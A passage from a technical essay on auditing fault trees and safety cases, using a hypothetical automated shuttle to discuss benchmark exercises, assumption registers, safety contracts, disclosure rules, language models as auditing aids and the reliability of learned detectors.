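The shuttle's tree predicts 0.2 failures to stop in 100,000 demands. If the fleet had three failures in that many demands, the prediction would be seriously in doubt, because the chance of three or more at that rate is only about 1 in 900. The absence of accidents is much weaker evidence. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant with a predicted accident rate of one in a million years. Forty years without an accident would be almost no evidence for that prediction, since a plant with an accident rate of one in 1,000 years would also have a 96 per cent chance of having no accident in that time.

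The operator can test the assumptions sooner by counting failures lower in the tree, which are more frequent. In 100,000 demands, the camera detector should miss about 100 people. If the detectors are independent, the lidar detector should also miss an average of 0.1 of these people. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, it should miss about 5. The shuttle's log contains no detection when both detectors miss, so the operator needs a separate way to count joint misses, such as having staff review video.

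Pasman and Rogers describe a more formal version for process plants. Over 20 to 30 years, analysts count alarms, shutdowns, small leaks and other events that could have led to a serious accident. A statistical model combines counts from the whole industry with those from one plant to estimate how often the rare accident occurs. The estimate still depends on the analyst knowing how minor events develop into major ones. For the shuttle, counting camera misses would help little if the worst accidents came from lost stop commands.

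### When separate teams analyse the same plant

An audit examines one team's choices. Giving several teams the same system and comparing their answers can also show how much those choices matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised four such exercises for nuclear risk assessment, covering system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident sequences. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews all four. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams studied the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise.

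In an early exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range for its own result, and these ranges were considerably narrower than the differences between the teams' results. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall this in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, the final report on a later exercise called ASSURANCE. An error range usually covers the uncertainty a team has recognised, but another team may have drawn the boundary elsewhere or chosen a different database.

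In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams analysed an ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents, visited the site together and could question the staff, but each team used its own methods. Six calculated accident frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require. When the results differed widely, the organisers compared the teams' assumptions, set common values for some of those assumptions and had the six teams recalculate.

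| Accident | First results, per year | Highest divided by lowest | With common assumptions, per year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Major leak from the feed pipe | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
| Break at the truck loading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
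| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Two teams' results for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of more than 8,000, although their failure rates per metre differed only by a factor of two. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and the other assumed 900 metres in constant use. Once all the teams assumed 10 metres in use for 8,000 hours a year, nearly all the disagreement disappeared. The headline figures didn't show these assumptions, but anyone with the teams' worksheets could have found them in minutes.

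The loading arm was harder to resolve. One team split the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves too soon, a defective flange and a badly connected one. Generic data existed only for the broken arm, so the team guessed the rest, and the guesses dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But nobody knew the true frequency, and considering more causes may bring a team closer to it.

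They describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, apart from the loading arm, but by their own figures the truck's tank also exceeds that range. Its spread grew from a factor of 150 to 3,100 after the teams adopted common assumptions. For the ship's loading arm, the spread was still about 600.

The teams even defined the accident differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered only damage to part of the roof. These differences matter because planners use such analyses to decide how close to a plant people may live. For a rupture of one of the pressurised tanks, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres.

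Some of the spread came from the exercise itself. The teams had only one site visit, and Lauridsen and colleagues admit they defined some accidents ambiguously. A team working for the plant's owner could have measured the pipe. But the teams in ASSURANCE knew that others would check their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### How much the number is worth

Manion (2007), in *The epistemology of fault tree analysis*, argues that the method depends on "numerous unproven, even false assumptions" and that risk assessors have an ethical duty to consider everyone a risk affects. The shuttle's tree illustrates the first point well. But Manion has little evidence on how large the resulting errors are. Rae and colleagues checked his statement that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, and traced it to an earlier author who offered it only as a hypothetical.

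Their own critique is more precise because it separates three claims made for quantified risk assessment. The first is that the total is accurate enough to compare with a limit. They reject this because a method cannot be accurate if it gives different teams very different answers, and differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common in the benchmark exercises they reviewed. The second is that quantified analysis improves safety more cost-effectively than other methods, which they consider plausible but untested. The third is only that it does some good, which they accept but think too weak to justify the expense.

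Their argument against accuracy applies to the shuttle. An estimate can show that a system meets a limit only if the error is smaller than the gap between the two, which for the shuttle is a factor of five. In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates for each accident differed by at least a factor of about six, even after the teams had adopted common assumptions. ASSURANCE studied an ammonia plant, and a shuttle developer with good test data might do better. Rae and colleagues overstate the case slightly when they say that the teams in these exercises used common data. The ASSURANCE teams had common documents but took failure rates from different databases. This makes little difference to the reader of a safety case, because the choice of database also affects the estimate.

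Rae and colleagues want to keep quantified analysis because they think it probably helps people design safer systems when they do it well. They cite Apostolakis, who argued in 2004 that quantification helps engineers set priorities, combine knowledge from different fields and find where they need more research. He chose not to defend the total itself. Pasman and Rogers also want to keep quantified analysis, but with ranges instead of single values, a practice they call essential and still uncommon.

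ASSURANCE provides some support for this position. The six teams that calculated frequencies got different numbers, but they agreed that a rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely accident and nearly agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team, which only counted barriers, put the same rupture among the most likely accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that a count of barriers is not very informative unless someone also judges how good each barrier is. Counting alone treats strong and weak barriers alike, so avoiding probabilities did not remove the problem of unstated assumptions.

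Rankings can still be wrong when every team leaves out the same thing, as happened with the shuttle's importance measures. Keeping the calculation is easiest to justify when reviewers use it to find which assumptions could change the decision, and hardest when a developer presents a total just below the limit as proof of safety.

### Language models as auditing aids

Much of an audit is tedious, so language models are attractive as assistants, but the tests published in 2026 cover only parts of the job. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) converted 126 fault trees into text and tested whether models could use them to diagnose faults. In each of 3,130 cases, a model received a tree and questioned a simulated user, who gave vague answers and sometimes corrected an earlier mistake. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all the faults in 53.76 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues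 attribute the failures mainly to poor planning.

The benchmark treats each tree as correct, so it tests diagnosis rather than auditing. A model could follow a tree perfectly without ever checking whether an event is missing or whether two events share a cause. Language models also drafted all but three of the trees, although experts reviewed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may do better, but a higher score on this test would still be weak evidence that they can find unstated assumptions.

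*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that task. It presents a tool that uses language models for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. It lists typical failures of such tools: citing a safety standard that does not apply or exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, and keeping no record of how the model produced its answer. A reviewer who relied on such a tool could add undisclosed assumptions to those already in the fault tree.

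To reduce these failures, they gave the models 21 written principles, including a ban on fabrication. In a small test with adversarial prompts (n = 20), the mean safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. When they had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered all eight principles for governing such a tool, while a weaker pair covered three.

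These results warrant caution because Tetteh and colleagues tested their own tool and measured coverage by searching the text for certain wording, which does not establish that the analysis was right. They report that an early run suggested a jump to full coverage, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings. This is a good reason for a reviewer to repeat a model's analysis before relying on it.

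The tool uses ordinary code to list every combination of controller, command and type of error, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This approach would transfer well to fault trees. A program could list every pair of events that share a cut set, and a language model could suggest shared causes for each pair. An engineer would still have to check the suggestions. If the developer had used the same model to draft the tree, the audit might repeat the tree's omissions, so the reviewer should ask which model the developer used.

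## What a safety case should disclose, and in what form

An audit needs access to worksheets and test reports, and each new reviewer has to start again. The developer can save much of this work by listing the assumptions in the safety case, but bare statements aren't enough. A regulator who reads only "The detectors fail independently" can't tell whether anybody has checked this, or how far it can be from the truth before the shuttle no longer meets its limit.

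### The assumption register

An assumption register records the answers to such questions in eight fields. The table explains each field and gives the entry for the assumption that the shuttle's two detectors are independent.

| Field | What belongs there | Entry for the two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A sentence that could turn out to be false | When the camera detector misses a person, the lidar detector is no more likely than usual to miss the same person. |
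| Place in the tree | The gate, event or boundary that depends on it | The AND gate over the two detector misses |
| Value and range | The figure in the tree, and other plausible figures | In the tree, the lidar detector misses 0.1 per cent of the people the camera detector misses. Plausible figures run from about 1 to 15 per cent. |
| Basis | Measurement, data from similar parts, or judgement | Judgement, because the sensors work on different principles. Nobody has run both detectors on the same demands. The range comes from the IEC 61508 checklist for sensors and from fire detectors on oil and gas installations. |
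| Break-even value | The value at which the claim stops being true | 0.9 per cent, if the brake is tested daily |
| Sign that it is false | An observation, with a number | Two or more joint misses in 100,000 demands |
| Owner | A named person who can get the data | The developer's head of perception safety, using video from the operator |
| Response | What happens, and how soon | Shuttles run only with a safety driver from the same day. The developer tells the regulator within three days and withdraws the claim until it has recalculated. |

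The whole plausible range is above the break-even value. A developer who filled in this entry honestly would see that the safety case was not ready to submit, even though the fault tree's total is one-fifth of the limit. The developer could then measure the joint misses, claim less, or change the design.

The roughly 330,000 demands needed to measure joint misses would include only about 330 people whom the camera detector missed. The developer could find about 330 such people sooner by searching recordings from earlier drives, as long as the search doesn't favour people who are easy to see.

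The threshold in the "sign that it is false" field, two joint misses in 100,000 demands, is a compromise between false alarms and missed dependence. If the detectors are independent, the count will reach two by chance only about 1 time in 200. It will reach two about 96 per cent of the time if the beta factor is 5 per cent, but only 23 per cent of the time if the beta factor is exactly at the break-even value. Acting on a single joint miss would raise that 23 per cent to 59 per cent, but would give a false alarm in about one period in ten. Every joint miss is also a failure to stop unless somebody intervenes, so the developer should count them while a safety driver is still on board.

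The break-even value depends on the brake test interval, so the entry should refer to the brake's entry. Some assumptions, such as that the tree leaves nothing out, have no obvious value. For that one, the register can still record how large the total for missing failures would have to be to make the claim false.

### Tying an assumption to the argument

Readers can easily overlook a register in an appendix, so the argument should refer to it. In Goal Structuring Notation, the developer can draw an assumption node, label it with the number of the register entry, and attach it to a goal or a strategy. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an assumption on a strategy concerns how the smaller claims support the larger one. An independence assumption belongs there because, even if each detector does miss 1 person in 1,000, the conclusion about the two together can be false.

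An assumption node has no space for the reasons to accept the assumption. Version 3 of the notation added assurance claim points for such reasons. *A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) had proposed the idea. An assurance claim point is a small black square on a link or node, with a label that refers to a separate argument for trusting that part of the diagram. The argument may be a paragraph of text or another diagram.

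If the author puts the square on the link between the shuttle's goal and the fault tree, it should lead to the reasons for thinking that this tree is enough to support the goal, including any data on joint misses. A square on the circle that stands for the fault tree should lead to reasons for trusting the document itself, such as a check of the arithmetic, though a tree with perfect arithmetic can still be poor support for the goal.

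Reviewers can also use the notation to record objections. They draw a dashed arrow from the counter-evidence to whatever it challenges, and put a cross through that part if the challenge succeeds. The working group warns that people often challenge valid evidence when the real problem is how the author has used it. If the shuttle's video showed joint misses, the cross would belong on the independence assumption, and nobody would need to redo the test reports for the individual detectors.

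### Safety contracts

British rules have long required companies to keep safety cases up to date. Jaradat and Bate, in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, cite railway regulations of 1994 that required a company to revise its safety case whenever the contents would otherwise become "inaccurate or incomplete". They add that safety standards give little advice on finding the parts affected by a change.

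Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, propose doing this with safety contracts derived from the fault tree. The analyst calculates a break-even value for each basic event and ranks the events by how small a relative increase would break the limit. The engineers then pick out those likely to change. Each of these gets a contract. For the shuttle's brake, it would read roughly as follows:

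- Guarantee: the shuttle fails to stop on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands.
- Assumption 1: only the brake's failure probability increases.
- Assumption 2: it increases by no more than 8 in a million.
- Assumption 3: brake failures remain independent of every other event.
- Assumption 4: the logic of the fault tree stays the same.

The author writes the contract's identifier next to the event in the fault tree and next to the goal in the argument. When somebody proposes a change, an engineer compares the new probability with the contract. An increase within the contract's limit requires only an updated figure, but a larger one breaks the contract, and the developer then has to reconsider the goal marked with that identifier. For example, switching from daily to monthly brake tests would add 29 in a million to the probability and break this contract.

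Jaradat and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system from an aerospace guideline. The system may lose its braking commands on no more than 3.3 in 100,000 flights, and the tree gives 0.15 in 100,000. The event whose probability can rise least is a monitor wrongly reporting a failure. Its probability is 8 × 10⁻⁷ and can rise by 3.150 × 10⁻⁵, to a ceiling of 3.2304 × 10⁻⁵. The printed contract, however, gives the ceiling as the permitted increase. An engineer who followed it could approve a change that raised the top event's probability to about 3.38 in 100,000, above the limit. This small slip shows why a register should label each figure as a value or a change in value.

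Jaradat and Bate also acknowledge a more basic weakness in the contracts, which is that each one allows for a change to a single event, whereas real changes often affect several. In the braking system, a new power supply for one channel would normally mean a new one for the other. They therefore extend the method by sharing the available margin among all the events, which lowers the ceilings sharply. A power supply could fail more than 2,000 times as often if nothing else changed, but less than five times as often if all the events did.

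The same is true of the shuttle on a smaller scale. The brake's failure probability or either detector's miss rate can increase ninefold on its own without exceeding the limit. If all three increase by the same factor, they reach the limit at 2.7.

Even the extended method starts by assuming that events are independent. A contract for the camera detector would allow its miss rate to rise to 0.009, assuming that its misses remained independent of the lidar detector's. The contract would at least state this assumption in writing, and could refer to the register entry. But it would give no warning if the assumption failed, because the detectors can start missing the same people without any change in a basic event's probability.

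### Checking contracts against operating data

In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat extend contracts to systems already in use. A program divides a component's count of dangerous failures by its operating hours and compares the result with the maximum rate in the contract. If the observed rate is too high, the contract points to the affected event in the fault tree and the affected claim. They place the contract for the top event at the assurance claim point between the claim and the fault tree, and put contracts for single components in the separate argument about whether the failure rates are trustworthy.

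Their example is a guided vehicle that carries goods around a factory and detects obstacles with two lidar sensors. The fault tree gives a probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ for losing obstacle detection, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assume a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour for the vehicle's control system and calculate a maximum of 3.41 × 10⁻¹².

However, the figure from the tree is the probability of a failure within a year of 8,760 hours, whereas the limit is per hour. The rate per hour is only 8.4 × 10⁻¹², so the true margin is far larger than it seems. This mistake is conservative, but it would cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 vehicles ran continuously for ten years and one control system failed. The observed rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 3,000 times the contract's ceiling but still well within the limit. A register entry with the units and the exposure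 time would probably have revealed the problem.

All of these demonstrations use invented systems. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) describes as preliminary the finding that contracts can make maintenance easier. *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems* (Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues) treats some incompleteness in contracts as inevitable. An unbroken contract therefore shows only that none of the problems its author anticipated has occurred.

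### Assumptions that come with a component

The shuttle's developer buys the lidar detector, so the supplier made some of the assumptions behind its miss rate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how a supplier can pass on such assumptions with the component. The supplier writes an assurance case (the general term for safety cases and similar arguments) for the component alone. It guarantees some property of the component if certain conditions hold, for example that the power supply stays within a given range. The manufacturer then checks whether another component guarantees each condition.

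Some conditions are beyond the control of any other component. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if the heat is detectable through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. The shuttle's lidar detector might similarly depend on pedestrians' clothes reflecting enough laser light. The shuttle operator can't tell pedestrians what to wear, so the developer would have to find out how common dark clothes are on the route and include them in the miss rate, or use the shuttle somewhere else.

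They describe a file for carrying this information, the Digital Dependability Identity, which has the component's assurance case at its centre and links each assumption to the analysis that produced it, such as the component's fault tree. A manufacturer could then see why the supplier had imposed a condition and judge whether it mattered in the new vehicle.

The evidence is harder to reuse across systems than the conditions are. Bate notes that much of the review, analysis and test evidence for certification is specific to one system. A lidar detector tested on the roof of a delivery van scans people from a different height than it would on the shuttle. The supplier can honestly record a miss rate of 0.001 for the van, but the shuttle's developer needs a new entry, based on the van data but with a wider range.

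A supplier might also offer a certificate of compliance with a safety standard instead of an assurance case. Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without seeing the argument that these documents make the system safe. That argument stays implicit and may depend on assumptions from when experts wrote the standard. One such assumption is that safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine. The manufacturer can't tell from a certificate whether that is still true of the component.

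### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case and expects the developer to keep checking it with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

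The average speed of the shuttle would be an ordinary performance figure unless some claim depended on it, for instance because the detectors were tested at no more than 20 km/h. Only then would it be a safety performance indicator. The standard leaves the thresholds to the developer, who can take most of them from a register that includes break-even values.

| Assumption | What the operator measures | Claim is false beyond |
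|---|---|---|
| The detectors miss people independently | Share of camera misses that the lidar detector also misses | 0.9 per cent |
| The brake is tested daily | Interval between brake tests | 9 days |
| The software loses no stop commands | Lost commands per million sent | 8 |
| The test images match the road | Share of demands at night or in rain | Depends on the miss rates in these conditions |

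The developer should set warning levels below these values, since no margin is left at the break-even value. A brake test that is a day late is a good early warning because it comes before any danger to a pedestrian. Lost commands are also easy to count. The shuttle brakes hundreds of times a day for traffic lights and passenger stops, and each time the software can compare the commands sent with those received. Joint misses give the least warning because someone is already in the shuttle's path when one occurs.

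Some assumptions cannot be monitored directly. For example, a brake failure probability of 1 in a million is too low for a small fleet to check, so the operator can only monitor what that figure depends on, such as the test interval and the number of faults that the tests find. Each indicator also needs an owner with the authority to stop the vehicles when it shows that the claim is false.

### What current rules require

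After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information, even where company employees review it on the agency's behalf. This includes the failure modes and safety assessments of systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Flight manuals must describe these systems and how the crew should respond if they fail. Congress also told the FAA to require that applicants proposing significant design changes submit the data and assumptions underlying their safety assessments and update those assessments after later changes.

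The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024) explains how to show that aircraft systems are safe enough. Applicants who follow it should give the sources of failure rates, describe their precautions against common-cause failures and support any assumptions. The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer can propose another method, but the regulation it accompanies is binding. That regulation deals well with hidden faults. If the safety calculation depends on a periodic inspection to find such a fault, the inspection can become a mandatory part of the maintenance instructions. Under a rule like this, the shuttle's operator would have known about the daily brake test.

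The public sees little of this. A passengers' group asked the FAA for documents that Boeing had submitted to get the 737 MAX flying again, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them.

When an American nuclear plant operator uses a risk assessment to support a licence application, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks it, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, to identify the assumptions that matter to the decision. Independent reviewers from the industry check the model against a published standard. The full model normally stays with the operator, where the Commission's staff can audit it. Applications are generally public, apart from commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker.

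*Safety Assessment Principles*, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes for its inspectors, says a safety case should identify where it is optimistic or uncertain and how much this matters. It also sets a floor for common-cause failure. A safety case should generally not claim that redundant or diverse parts fail together on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and the floor may have to be higher for complex or novel systems. The shuttle's tree uses 1 in a million for the two detectors. At ONR's floor, the total would be 11 in a million, and the claim would fail without any debate about beta factors.

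The floor is also a judgement, but it is published and applies to everybody. ONR can see the whole safety case, and the plant's own independent assessors review it first. For new reactor designs, the vendors publish edited safety reports and ONR publishes its assessments. Safety cases for operating plants are not routinely public.

**Automated vehicles.** Rules for road vehicles vary more. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the manufacturer gives the approval authority a formal description of the system. The manufacturer keeps the confidential safety analysis, which may include fault trees, but assessors can inspect it on site. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information in certain circumstances, though the government does not plan to have the full scheme in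 force until 2027.

At the start of 2026, US federal rules required companies to report certain crashes but not to submit a safety case before putting an automated vehicle on the road. A company that follows UL 4600 has an independent assessor review its safety case, but the standard doesn't require the company to publish the result.

| | Assessor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Company employees acting for the FAA see much of the analysis | Receives the assessments of critical systems | Sees very little |
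| US nuclear plants | Industry reviewers see the model | Receives the key assumptions and can audit the rest | Sees most of the application |
| UK nuclear plants | The plant's own independent assessors see the safety case | Can see everything | Sees edited reports on new designs |
| Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 157 | Inspects the confidential analysis on site | Receives the formal description and can inspect the rest | Sees very little |
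| US automated vehicles | Sees the safety case if the company follows UL 4600 | Receives crash reports | Sees crash reports, some with passages removed |

The nuclear rules come closest to specifying what a register would contain, because they call for both the assumption and its importance. The aviation rules are better at getting assumptions to the people who have to act on them. For example, a mandatory inspection interval reaches the mechanic even if nobody at the airline has read the safety assessment.

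### Objections to disclosure

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In 2022 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application secret, and a state judge granted its request. Most of a register is less sensitive than a permit application. Competitors would learn little from the fact that nobody has measured joint misses, or that the claim fails at 0.9 per cent. The test images and detector designs are more valuable, but the company can show them to an assessor and a regulator in confidence, as UN Regulation No. 157 allows.

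Tiered access of this kind leaves the public dependent on the people with access, who failed to catch the problems with the 787 battery and the Nimrod. Assessors who can inspect the documents only on a company's premises also have less chance to notice a problem later. Publishing the assessor's name, the entries they checked and the kind of basis for each entry would partly remedy this, because outsiders could at least see when a figure was a guess.

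Disclosure can also help attackers. If the register recorded that a low sun blinds the camera detector, somebody might try to blind it with a bright lamp. The developer can publish the miss rate and keep the conditions confidential, as nuclear regulators do with details that affect security. But pedestrians would also benefit from knowing when the shuttle is less likely to detect them, and the developer can't tell the public without also telling attackers. The case for telling the public is stronger when people can easily discover the weakness by watching the vehicle, because keeping it secret then provides little protection.

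Another objection is that readers would miss what matters among the detail, much as the description of MCAS got lost among Boeing's documents. The developer should therefore rank the entries by their effect on the result and include in the safety case itself those that could reverse its conclusion. For the shuttle, half a dozen entries would be enough, and the rest could go in an appendix.

But the ranking depends on the model, and will put an assumption too low if the model treats it wrongly. In the aircraft example, the power supplies look harmless as long as only one event changes at a time. The developer also decides what to rank. A regulator can check the ranking by choosing a few entries from the bottom of the list and asking the developer to recalculate with several values changed together.

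Lawyers may advise against a register because it would show, after an accident, that the company knew of a weakness. This fear is reasonable, since an entry that reads "Judgement. Nobody has run both detectors on the same demands" would be damaging evidence if the company had then done nothing. But concealment can also be expensive. In its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing accepted penalties and compensation of more than $2.5 billion. American law also lets the FAA keep some safety information confidential when airlines and their staff volunteer it, to encourage reporting.

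Such protection is a weaker answer for a safety case, because a company has to write one anyway and a court may order the company to produce it. A small developer that expects no accident may still find it cheaper not to disclose its assumptions. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be least complete where the assumptions are most doubtful. Legal duties such as those in the American aviation act and the British vehicle act change this incentive if the authorities can detect omissions.

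The hardest objection to answer is that a register would become a formality, as the Nimrod's hazard log did. Companies could fill in the register's eight fields mechanically, giving "engineering judgement" as the basis for every assumption and naming the same manager as the owner of each.

Some fields are harder to fake than others. Any reviewer can repeat a break-even calculation or check whether an owner has this month's count of joint misses. Reviewers can also pick entries at random, ask the owner for the latest data, and check whether anybody carried out the stated response the last time a value crossed its threshold. None of this proves that registers make systems safer. Jaradat and colleagues left a case study of their contracts to future work. The nuclear industry has long experience with listed assumptions, but it also has strong regulators and large specialist staffs, which a shuttle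 company may not have.

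## A learned model as a component in the fault tree

The developer can fill in the register entry for the shuttle's brake with a failure rate, a test interval and the share of faults that the test finds. The tree also has a failure probability for the camera detector, 0.001 per demand, but little of that information exists for it. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted to fit labelled examples. How often it misses a person depends on who steps into the road, the light, and which version of the weights the shuttle is running.

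### Why a detector is unlike a valve

A basic event usually describes a part that worked and then stopped working, such as a valve that sticks or leaks, and engineers know most of the ways a valve can do so. A learned model's weights do not wear out, so a failure rate per hour makes no physical sense for them. A detector that finds one person and misses another the next day has not changed in between. Software can still be dangerous without wearing out, as the Therac-25 showed. The computer that runs the model can break down, but the analyst can treat that like any other hardware failure.

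The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are limits on what a system can do even when every part works as designed. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how these insufficiencies lead to accidents. For example, gaps in the training data leave the model with a weakness that has no effect until a particular input exposes it.

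Nobody can list these weaknesses completely. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that data take the place of a specification for a learned component, and that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An engineer listing failure modes in advance would have been unlikely to include a dog in snow.

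Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once, so the old failure data may no longer apply, as they would if a mechanic had replaced a valve with another of the same type. Suppose the shuttle's developer retrains the camera detector, and its misses in a million test demands fall from 1,000 to 800. The new version could find 700 people whom the old one missed but miss 500 whom the old one found. If many of those 500 were wheelchair users, the detector would have become more dangerous to them even though its average miss rate had improved.

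A learned model used on public roads has to be retrained, because new kinds of vehicle and clothing keep appearing there. The National Academies conclude that systems in such settings must keep learning about their surroundings. Each time the developer retrains the model, the new version replaces the component that the safety case describes.

### What looking inside can show

A reviewer can read every weight in the detector, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "people have legs". Researchers therefore try to prove properties of the whole network, or examine what its internal signals respond to.

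A verification program tries to prove that no small change to a given image would alter the network's output. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such program, AI2, could not verify any of four image classifiers, even around a single test image. For three of the four, sampling suggested that a random change of the same size had less than 1 chance in 10¹⁸ of causing an error. The National Academies report that such methods do not scale to large networks, which leaves testing as the main form of verification. Even a successful proof would cover only tiny changes to one image, not changes as large as the difference between a person in sunshine and the same person in heavy rain.

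Examining internal signals can reveal what a network relies on. If the developer found that the camera detector depended on seeing legs, it could expect trouble detecting people in long coats or behind parked cars, and measure the weakness with test images of both. However, failing to find a bad cue does not show that there is none. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal steps behind a language model's answers and reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Future research may well do better, but no study of the network alone can produce the figure in the fault tree, because that figure also depends on what the detector encounters on the road.

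### A miss rate belongs to a mix of situations

Suppose the camera detector misses 0.0002 of people by day and 0.005 at night. Its overall miss rate is an average, weighted by the operational profile:

miss rate = (share of demands by day × 0.0002) + (share at night × 0.005)

| Share of demands at night | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.00068 |
| About 17 per cent | 0.001 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0026 |
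| 100 per cent | 0.005 |

The figure in the tree is therefore right only if about one demand in six occurs at night, but the shuttle could drive more at night than that and still meet its claim. If nothing else changed, the camera's miss rate could rise to 0.009 before the total exceeded the limit. Even a shuttle that ran only at night would therefore comply if the lidar detector stayed as good as before and still failed independently of the camera. This is fairly plausible in darkness, since a lidar supplies its own light, but not in fog or heavy rain.

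The profile is based on demands, not hours, so the timetable does not give it directly. If 10 per cent of the shuttle's driving hours are at night, but people step in front of it twice as often per hour then as by day, 18 per cent of demands occur at night and the miss rate is about 0.0011.

A developer with separate day and night miss rates can recalculate the overall rate for a new route, but only if each rate is based on enough data. In a test of 10,000 demands with 10 per cent at night, the night rate of 0.005 would come from five misses. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.012, so the miss rate for an equal mix of day and night demands could be anywhere between 0.0009 and 0.006.

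Day and night are only one way to divide up driving conditions. Burton argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated car, and that any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation. Medical systems have the same problem. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Its errors increase because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and cases that were rare in the training data are common at the new hospital.

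Restricting the shuttle to conditions that the developer has tested helps if the restriction is easy to enforce. A clock can keep the shuttle off the road at night. A ban on driving in heavy rain is harder to enforce if the shuttle recognises rain with a learned model, because, as the National Academies observe, that model will make errors too. The shuttle might then drive in heavy rain even though the miss rate in the fault tree applies only to dry conditions.

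### Three looks at the same person

A figure of 0.001 per person may itself be the result of a multiplication that does not appear in the tree. Suppose the camera detector misses a person in one frame out of ten, and the shuttle brakes if it finds the person in any of three frames. If the misses in different frames are independent, the chance of missing the person altogether is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

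But the frames may be only a tenth of a second apart. The light, the clothes and the background hardly change in that time, so a person who is hard to see in one frame is probably hard to see in the next.

Suppose the detector misses the same 1 per cent of people in every frame, and its misses of everyone else are independent between frames. Its average miss rate can still be 0.1 per frame, but the probability that it misses a person in every frame is at least 0.01, and about 0.0107 for three frames. With ten frames, the probability is still just over 0.01, while the calculation that assumes independence gives 1 in 10 billion.

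Putting 0.0107 into the shuttle's tree raises the total to about 12 in a million, which is over the limit, even if the lidar detector is independent of the camera.

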